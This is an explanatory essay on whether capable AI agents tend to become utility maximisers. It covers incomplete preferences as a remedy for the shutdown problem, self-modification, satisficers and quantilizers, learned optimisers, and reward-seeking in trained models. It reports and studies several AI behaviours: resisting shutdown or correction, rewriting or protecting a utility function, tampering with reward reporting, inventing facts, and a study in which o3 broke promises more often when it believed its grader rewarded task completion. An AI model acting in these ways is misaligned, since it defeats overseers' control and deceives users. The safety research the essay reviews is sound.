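How much resolve an agent needs depends on which axiom it violates. The resolute agent in the Allais case has to turn down a guaranteed million that it currently prefers. An agent with cyclic preferences could refuse every offer from the trader who asks for $1, but it would have to refuse C even though it prefers C to A. Thornley's rule requires much less resolve because it only settles choices on which the agent has no preference. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness. If completeness fails, those arguments don't apply, and premise 1 loses much of its support in the case of the other axioms too.

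### Subagents and contracts

John Wentworth had rejected premise 1 in his 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*. He described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. It behaves like a committee of subagents that have different utility functions and can each veto any trade.

Thornley notes that an agent that trades only for something strictly better can miss out on improvements. Suppose the agent has A, and someone will offer it B for A and then an improved A for B. The agent refuses the first trade because it doesn't prefer B to A, so it never gets the improved A.

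Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, because the subagents could all gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose a committee has two members, P and Q, and will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One offer would give P a gain of 3 and Q a loss of 1, and the other would do the reverse. Each member would veto the offer that gives them a loss, but if they agree in advance to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of 1.

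| Plan | P's expected gain | Q's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the offer that favours P | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the offer that favours Q | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

If both members use their vetoes, the committee refuses whichever offer arrives, and neither member gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 1. A committee that keeps making such agreements will come to trade off its members' interests at fixed rates, and so will have a utility function.

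Critics of this argument reply that contracts can be expensive to make, and that parties who hide information from one another often fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. They also point out that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without containing a committee, for example because it lacks information or computing power.

The example also shows that an agent can avoid domination without filling every gap in its preferences. An agent that compares whole plans will rule out refusing either offer, since accepting either is better for both members. It can still choose any of the other three plans. Each of these is best for some fixed weighting of P's and Q's interests, so in this one decision the agent acts like a maximiser. A reader of Thornley's essay conjectured more generally that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as though it picks a utility function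 at random before each game and then maximises it. Thornley said this roughly matched an existing theorem. If the agent picks again before the next game, there may be no single utility function that fits its choices across many games.

Thornley's rule may limit how freely the agent can roll again, because the options it turns down in one game can restrict its choices in the next. After choosing A over B, it can't swap A for a worsened B, though it can still choose either A or an improved B. Another reader argued that an agent with enough past choices would look as if it had complete preferences. Thornley accepted this for a sufficiently wide variety of choices, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. The agent must also use resources to remember what it has turned down.

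### Bales's analysis

In a 2023 analysis, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects both premises. Unlike Thornley, he accepts that there are money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence. His objection to premise 1 is about continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but won't give up B for a gamble with any risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent or one in a billion. This doesn't expose the agent to a sure loss, though it may seem strange. An AI system that counted infinite suffering as infinitely bad might reasonably behave this way.

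Bales argues against premise 2 that being exploitable in principle often does an agent little harm, because someone has to know about the flaw in its preferences, want to take advantage of it and be able to make the right offers. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from threats, lies or a trader who knows more about the stock market.

Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies face fierce competition and still use majority voting, so probably either the cycles do them little harm or the voting has benefits that make up for it. Bales treats this as suggestive rather than decisive.

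Removing such flaws also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could go into making the system better at something else, and exact maximisation is computationally intractable for an agent with a sufficiently detailed picture of the world. An AI system with cyclic preferences might have reason not to build a successor without them. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that preferred A to C would pay to swap C for A, and the original system would regard that as paying for a worse outcome.

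Bales accepts the weaker claim that pressure to avoid exploitation should move AI systems closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where others could easily exploit them. But this tells us little about what a system will do unless we also know something about its goals, since a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour. He suggests using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory.

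### Using gaps to keep agents shutdownable

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley suggests training agents to have preferential gaps, and therefore incomplete preferences. The aim is to keep the agents useful without giving them a motive to resist being shut down.

An agent with complete preferences is hard to keep neutral about when it shuts down. If it prefers to run longer, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it prefers to shut down sooner, it has a reason to get the button pressed, which makes it of little use. Designers could try to make it exactly indifferent, but if running longer then became slightly more attractive, the agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, and if it became slightly less attractive, the agent would have a reason to seek shutdown.

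A gap is more robust than indifference, because slightly improving one option doesn't make the agent prefer it. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose a factory robot of this kind could spend $1 of its earnings on blocking its off switch. This would make a long run more likely, but the robot doesn't prefer longer runs. It would also leave the robot $1 poorer in a run of any given length, which the robot does care about, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right that agents gain by filling their gaps, a capable agent might gradually lose this neutrality.

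To train such agents, Thornley proposes lowering the reward an agent gets for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random and pursuing its goal well within each run. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues reported a first test with simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds and could delay their shutdown. The agents learned to choose shorter and longer runs fairly evenly and to collect coins effectively in both.

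The experiment shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choices in a simple setting. These agents couldn't rewrite their own preferences or make plans about their designers, so their behaviour provides little evidence about whether a more capable system would keep the gaps in its preferences.

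## Would an agent that can change itself become a maximiser?

An agent that can inspect and rewrite itself could find and remove flaws in its preferences, even if it never meets a trader who knows how to exploit them. Omohundro relies on this possibility to argue that capable agents become maximisers. People often conflate two parts of his argument. The first is that an agent with conflicting preferences would turn itself into a maximiser. The second, for which the case is much stronger, is that a maximiser would preserve its utility function.

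### How self-improvement could remove conflicts

Suppose a program buys cables for an office by a rule of thumb. If two cables differ in price by more than £1, it buys the cheaper one. Otherwise it buys the better one.

| Cable | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| X | £10.00 | Basic |
| Y | £10.80 | Good |
| Z | £11.60 | Best |

The program prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because the prices in each pair are within £1 of each other. But it prefers X to Z, because Z costs £1.60 more. A trader could charge it a few pence for each swap and lead it back to the cable it started with.

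Omohundro calls a flaw like this a vulnerability: it uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards. If the program can examine its own code, it can foresee the swaps, count the pennies as waste and change its rule. It can then look for other flaws. Omohundro argues that an agent with no vulnerabilities left must behave as a maximiser. Agents with incomplete preferences are a problem for that last step, since they can avoid sure losses without a utility function.

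Evolution also removes wasteful behaviour, but only in situations that arise. Omohundro describes a male bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the species evolved, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. A self-improving system could look for flaws in how it would behave in situations it has never met. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro adds that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

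He also doubts that designers could stop a system from improving itself by locking it out of its own code, because it would try to get around the lock, perhaps by building another program to run the computations it can't run itself. This is plausible for a system that already pursues its goals by any available route, but less so for the cable-buying program, which might never consider its own code.

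### When a maximiser keeps its goal

Changing an agent's utility function changes everything it does afterwards. Omohundro concludes that maximisers will protect their utility functions, with a few exceptions. Besides the agent that adds a desire for revenge, he mentions one that deletes part of its utility function to save storage space, and one whose goal is about the contents of its own utility function.

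*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when this reasoning holds. In one of its models, an agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will use at the next step. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. The agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum utility of 1.

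Whether the agent types the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it wins 80 per cent of its games now, but would win only 1 per cent after the change because it would no longer care about winning.

| Type of agent | How it evaluates future games | Value per game without the change | Value per game with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 0.8 | 1 |
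| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming it will play as it does now | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, allowing for how it would actually play | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change and the realistic agent doesn't. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. They show that any new policy the realistic agent adopts will do as well as the original one, judged by the original utility function. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement, and Everitt and colleagues show that this restriction isn't needed.

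Maximisers therefore don't preserve their goals automatically. After the change, the hedonistic agent is still formally a maximiser, but its utility function now rates every action as equally good, so knowing that it is a maximiser doesn't help predict what it will do. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, and might be hard to stop.

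The result for realistic agents has limits. The chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won, since the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that function uses. The result also depends on the agent knowing what each modification would do. And a realistic agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly chosen utility function.

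The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses optimally from the start. It is good evidence that some maximisers would stay maximisers, but it isn't evidence about whether the cable-buying program would become one.

### Pressure without a guarantee

In a 2021 essay, Katja Grace makes a more cautious claim than Omohundro's. Grace argues that exploitable preferences create a force towards coherence, which can act through the agent itself, its designers or competition with other agents. This force changes how likely different outcomes are, but it does not guarantee that any agent becomes coherent.

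Her argument is partly a reply to Shah's point that some utility function fits any behaviour. She imagines two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. An observer could fit the same utility function to both cars, but only the second couple has a reason to change, and their car will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, a conflict inside an agent can push it to change even when its behaviour so far looks coherent.

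Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their former selves, with fewer internal conflicts. For example, an agent that is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball is more likely to settle on exactly twelve than to develop a new desire to ride a dolphin. It should also pursue its goals more effectively on average, because it no longer works against itself. But she doesn't know how strong the force pushing agents to reform is, and she notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. Computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long, so human history is only weak evidence about machines.

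AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists conditions for an agent to correct its own incoherence without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, face a large enough risk of loss to make the flaw a priority, respond to that risk by trying to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The cable-buying program could fail to meet any of these conditions. For example, it might conclude that losing money to the trader is good, because it approves of each swap that led to the loss.

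Grace also doubts that a truly incoherent agent should always want to become coherent, given its current preferences. To remove its cycle, the program would have to reverse at least one of those preferences. Similarly, Bales's agent with cyclic preferences would disapprove of a successor without them.

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, give further reasons for an agent not to become a maximiser. A maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might omit one from the function and lose it for good, so it could reasonably judge the change too dangerous. Like Bales, they think an agent may lose very little by being exploited, and they add that only a maximiser has to find tiny avoidable losses intolerable. Members of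 a group might also agree not to become maximisers because maximisers would be harder to live with.

Armstrong and his co-authors also point out that people aren't maximisers, and many show little interest in becoming more rational. One reader replied that someone who gives up some reasoning ability for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as a maximiser would. That reply accounts for that example, but not for people who could easily remove an inconsistency and don't care to. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that an AI system could develop as Omohundro describes, but that he needs further assumptions to show that it very likely would.

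### One cycle, several repairs

An agent that decides to reform its preferences still has to choose how. For example, the cable-buying program can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences.

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first | Cable it buys when all three are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| X over Z | Z, Y, X | The best |
| Y over X | X, Z, Y | The cheapest |
| Z over Y | Y, X, Z | The one in the middle |

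Each repair produces a transitive ranking and changes only one preference, so trying to remove the conflict with as little change as possible doesn't settle which repair to make. Suppose the program keeps the first two preferences it examines and infers the third. If it starts with X against Y and then Y against Z, it ends up with Z at the top. If it starts with Y against Z and then Z against X, it ends up with X at the top. Two copies of the program could therefore end up with different goals just because they examined their preferences in a different order, and the difference would become permanent if each then protected its new ranking, as a realistic maximiser would.

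A standard that favoured simplicity would give yet another result. The rule "always buy the cheapest" ranks the cables X, Y, Z and is simpler than any rule that would produce X, Z, Y, but it reverses two preferences instead of one.

Some repairs don't work. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently, so it makes them equal in value. But its preferences still form a cycle, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successful repairs.

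Path dependence doesn't rule out maximisation as an attractor, because every successful repair could still lead to some maximiser. But it could leave an observer unable to predict what an agent would end up wanting, even if the observer knew all of the agent's starting preferences and was certain that it would become coherent.

### When rules of thumb are the best choice

Exact maximisation often takes too much computation. A delivery robot can visit 15 stops in about 1.3 trillion different orders. At 1,000 orders a second, checking them all would take about 41 years. Better algorithms can solve a case this small quickly, but for many larger planning problems nobody knows a method that is both fast and exact. A robot that drives to the nearest remaining stop may take a longer route, but it can leave at once.

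In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging an agent by whether it runs the best program for its machine and environment, taking into account how long the program takes to decide. They called this bounded optimality. In 2020 the cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied a similar idea to people in a review of what they call resource-rational analysis. They argue that a mental shortcut that looks irrational may be the best use of limited time and attention.

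The cable-buying program's rule could be a short cut of this kind. Suppose its cycle costs 2p a day, and finding and fixing the flaw would take £50 of computing time. The repair would take almost seven years to pay for itself, so a program whose only goal was money might sensibly leave the flaw alone. If computing then became 100 times cheaper, the repair would pay for itself in 25 days. The cost of finding and fixing flaws can therefore stop an agent from fully becoming a maximiser, but the agent may get closer as it becomes more capable.

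Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for systems that push towards goals without being utility maximisers. Since exact maximisation is intractable, she counts every real goal-directed system as a pseudo-agent, including people. Pseudo-agents lie roughly on a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, and a system that also controls the windows is further along. A system near the far end would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

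Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that are even less like maximisers than people are. One could consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough of them, it might tidy a house reliably. But if none of its reflexes led it to examine itself, nothing inside it would push it to become more coherent, however well it tidied. She suggests that the tendency to reform oneself may be separate from how consistently one evaluates options. If so, better performance alone needn't start the process that Omohundro describes.

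### Satisficers

Some agents are designed to avoid maximising. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Armstrong considers an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that satisficing isn't a safe limit on an agent that can rewrite itself. A maximiser with the same utility function would expect at least as much utility as the satisficer, so becoming a maximiser is one way for the satisficer to reach its target. This may be easier than working out a complicated plan first.

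A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10, so she would expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets her target. But if she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she could decide to wait for the 10 and would not need to rewrite herself.

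Several readers objected to Armstrong's definition. A designer could instead cap the utility function so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips gives an expected total of ten, which would satisfy Armstrong's agent but be nearly worthless to the capped agent. However, the capped agent is already an expected utility maximiser, only with a less ambitious goal, so this design doesn't avoid maximisation either.

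Armstrong's argument also doesn't show that his kind of satisficer prefers to become a maximiser. If it can reach its target without changing, it has no reason to prefer either changing or staying as it is. But this indifference gives weak protection if the change is hard to reverse. Suppose a satisficer rewrites itself repeatedly, with a 1 per cent chance each time of becoming a maximiser that never changes back. The chance that it has become one is 63 per cent after 100 rewrites and 95 per cent after 300. A satisficer could avoid this drift if it stopped rewriting itself once it was content, or if its design ruled out maximising successors. As another reader pointed out, it might still build a separate machine that maximises, so its design would have to rule that out too.

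### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design called a quantilizer. It starts from a set of actions that people might plausibly take, ranks them by utility, and picks at random from the top few per cent. Taylor wanted to reduce the danger posed by maximisers. Her example, given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is a maximiser that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

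Suppose there are 1,000 trading plans that people are equally likely to follow, with profits of £1, £2 and so on up to £1,000. The most profitable plan also causes a crash that costs other people £1 million, a loss that the agent's utility function leaves out. A 10 per cent quantilizer picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans.

| Agent | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Average harm to others |
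|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | £500.50 | 0.1% | £1,000 |
| 10 per cent quantilizer | £950.50 | 1% | £10,000 |
| Maximiser | £1,000 | 100% | £1,000,000 |

The quantilizer gets 95 per cent of the maximiser's profit with a hundredth of the harm. It is at most ten times as likely to choose any given plan as an agent that imitates people. Ryan Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* that Taylor proved quantilizing achieves the highest utility possible when designers set such a limit. A quantilizer can therefore also count as a maximiser working under a constraint. The reference page *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

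A quantilizer isn't obviously stable if it can change itself. Rewriting itself as a maximiser would raise its expected profit, so that option would probably rank among the top 10 per cent. If the option makes up a millionth of the original set, the quantilizer has a one in 100,000 chance of picking it in any single decision, and a 63 per cent chance of picking it at least once in 100,000 independent decisions. The design gives the agent no reason to avoid the change, so its stability depends on keeping such options out of the original set or making few decisions.

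The protection also weakens if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If each of five steps is ten times as likely as it would be for a person, the whole plan can become 100,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole plans, but they would then need a realistic model of which long plans people would follow.

### Do values become simpler?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a way an agent could become coherent that doesn't depend on a fear of losses. He defines value systematization, in the essay *Value systematization*, as an agent learning to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. An assistant might start with separate aversions to misleading customers, falsifying records and hiding mistakes from its employer, and later treat them all as cases of a general commitment to accurate beliefs. The new value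 would also apply in situations the old ones didn't cover, such as when the assistant could correct a stranger's mistaken belief.

Ngo considers this the most plausible way for advanced AI systems to acquire broad goals that conflict with ours and give them a reason to seize power. It could happen even if nobody ever exploited the system, but only if something favoured simpler values. An agent could instead settle each conflict between its values by following whichever feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Even an agent with simpler values needn't be a maximiser. For example, an agent that obeys the simple, broad rule "never deceive anyone" may refuse to tell one lie to prevent ten others.

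An agent may also find it hard to systematise its values if it doesn't store them in a form it can find and edit. tsvibt (2025), in *Ah Motiva 2*, argues that a human value is spread through the mind rather than being one piece of brain matter, one concept or one plan. For example, seeing an old friend may bring a moment of warmth without reviving the habits that made up the friendship. tsvibt leaves open whether a more coherent mind would keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking.

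### Is strong coherence unnatural?

An author writing as DragonGod goes further in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. Besides satisfying the axioms, a strongly coherent system in DragonGod's sense has fixed final goals and chooses actions to maximise a single unchanging utility function over states of the world. DragonGod suspects that strong coherence is unnatural for general intelligence, because neither people nor other animals work this way and deep learning seems unlikely to produce it.

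The essay's alternative comes from shard theory, an account of how learning shapes values. It describes values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts and grow stronger or weaker depending on the reward they lead to. Evolution selected for a single result, reproductive success, but produced animals with many separate values. For example, fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but we now care about them for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as strong evidence against the idea that selection for an objective produces an agent with one fixed goal, but describes the whole essay as low-confidence speculation.

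One reader suggested a position between DragonGod's and Omohundro's. An agent could remove the conflicts it notices among its values and still not want to become a maximiser in every situation, because its present values would oppose that change. DragonGod asked another reader, who expects people to build strongly coherent agents, whether they would take a pill that turned them into a maximiser of a simple utility function. A person who values friendship, fairness and music has good reason to refuse if the function leaves any of these out. They have less reason to refuse if the function is detailed enough to include everything they value, though few people could write one down.

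Other readers argued that a species without strong coherence can still give rise to strongly coherent agents, since humans could build maximisers without becoming maximisers themselves. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a sophisticated maximiser directly, because the only known way to build sophisticated intelligent systems is to search for them with processes such as training. One reader answered that people or AI systems might gain that ability within a few years, since it is always possible to put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans and picks the best, even if the result is inefficient at first. While search remains the only method, an agent's refusal to rewrite itself matters less than what kind of agent the search tends to produce.

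## Do training and competition select for maximisers?

Developers make today's most capable systems by training neural networks, keeping the adjustments that raise a score. Training might therefore produce maximisers even if no agent ever rewrote itself, and customers or competition might then favour them.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and gets a numerical reward for the result. Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. A programming answer might earn 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In the notation of *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), x is the question, y is the model's answer and R(x, y) is the reward. The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, then makes this change after each answer:

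new θ = θ + η × R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here θ is the model's weights (its adjustable numbers), π(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the answer it produced, and η sets the size of the step. ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The update makes the model more likely to repeat an answer, to a degree that depends on the reward.

Suppose a model has one weight θ and gives answer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and answer B otherwise. Only A earns a reward. At θ = 0, the two answers are equally likely. If the model answers A, the gradient is 1/2, so a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of A to 62 per cent. If it answers B, nothing changes. The reward affects only the size of the change, and the update rule gives the model no description of what earned the reward.

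Many developers also train models on people's judgements. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how they fit a "reward model" to these judgements and use its scores as rewards. They add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the training works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0, a model trained with a β of 1 gives the worse answer 27 per cent of the time. The model comes close to maximising reward only when the penalty is small.

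Small differences in what earns reward can produce very different behaviour. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained language models using two reward models of equal accuracy. Neither reward model checked facts, but one rewarded confident details and the other rewarded a show of diligence. Models trained with the first invented details about non-existent things in 97 to 100 per cent of probes, while those trained with the second deflected factual questions in 67 to 98 per cent.

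Such results show which behaviour training selects, but not what the trained model represents or what goals it has. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, when every door in training is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Another agent might memorise the turns. All three would earn the same reward in training, and we could only tell them apart by testing them in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

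### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. This is close to an explicit maximiser. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good weights, and Hubinger and colleagues ask when it will produce a network that is also an optimiser.

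They expect this to be more likely when a system has to cope with many different situations. In their model, training has a fixed amount of optimisation, P, to divide among N situations that each require different behaviour. Optimisation spent on tuning habits has to be shared among the situations, while an ability to search helps in full in every one. If it costs f(x) to build a search of strength x, the total optimisation applied to each situation is

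(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². Training that maximises this total gives the following results:

| Number of situations | Contribution of tuned habits | Contribution of search | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 60 | 1.7 | 30 | 95% |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. A second reason to expect learned search is that it can be compact. A program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so training that favours simple solutions may favour search.

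Other features of training work against producing systems that search for plans. Some tasks don't need search. For example, simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses. A penalty on running time favours fixed rules over search. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, and say that this needs further study. A network could search for good plans but judge them by different standards on different occasions.

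Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found direct evidence that training can produce planning nobody built in. They studied a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal activity where it would later move and push boxes. The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They also improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

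To check whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered the internal activity so that it represented a longer route than the agent would normally take. The agent then walked the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30 per cent after random alterations. Changing the planned route of a box worked less often, in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

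This is strong evidence that training can produce a planner, but weaker evidence that it can produce a learned optimiser in the full sense, because Bush and colleagues didn't identify an explicit objective the network uses to score its plans. Sokoban also rewards planning unusually heavily, and the network's design lets it do several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

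### Is reward what the agent wants?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with policy gradients are unlikely to have reward as their goal, even though reward is the obvious candidate. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it could press it, but training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek the button. The robot may even have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press the button again and leave more rubbish on the floor.

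One reply is that training selects agents for getting reward, but Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as putting rubbish in bins. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but they require the agent to explore far more thoroughly than a real agent could. If these theorems applied to people, he says, their learning process could force them to cross the world for a rewarding drug.

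Turner's account fits shard theory, in which an agent has many separate values that depend on context. Hubinger and colleagues describe how training could instead produce a learned optimiser that searches for ways to achieve a single objective, which needn't be reward. In unfamiliar situations, a learned optimiser should find new routes to the same outcome, while an agent with many context-dependent values should pursue different outcomes as the cues around it change.

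Turner's argument is weaker for language models. His robot starts with no concept of reward, but a language model learns about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, which can then strengthen a tendency to think about them. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case, and he has since accepted that it makes reward optimisation more likely. He had also noted that thoughts about reward could be useful in every task, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, while each task-specific habit is useful in only a few. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

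Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while for the other these preferences were reversed. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it could keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

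| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations of neutral choices, such as which quotation marks to use, although its strength varied. More training made the model favour the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more often, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

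These results make it hard to claim that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to reward. They don't show that o3 had become a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task. The test also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that pursues it as a means to something else. And the results come from one training run, before the safety training a released model would get.

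The finding most relevant to the claim about maximisers is that sensitivity to the grader increased across many tasks at once. Sensitivity that carries over from one task to another is a step towards a single objective. However, a model can be very sensitive to its grader and still make choices that no utility function fits.

### An agent that can pursue any goal

Whatever an agent wants, it needs to know how its surroundings work to reach distant goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The environment's rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always has at least two possible actions. The agent receives a goal such as "go to the kitchen, then the garage". A goal's depth is the number of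 steps it contains. The theorem applies to agents whose chance of success, for every goal up to depth n, is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the environment's rules from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The observer tells it to push the door 100 times and achieve either at most k openings or more than k. The robot must signal which result it is aiming for with its first move. A competent robot aims for the more likely result, so as the observer raises k, it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at around 70. The observer can then estimate the probability that the door opens from the value of k at which the robot switches.

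If p is the true probability of some result of an action, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Agents that can handle longer plans must therefore have learned more accurate models. But nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of an agent that only needs to achieve its goal at the next step.

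In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the rules with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment.

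The theorem shows that the agent has a "world model" only in the sense that its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model when it plans. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term "world model" to many kinds of system. An explicit maximiser also needs a way to evaluate outcomes and a search process, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent has either.

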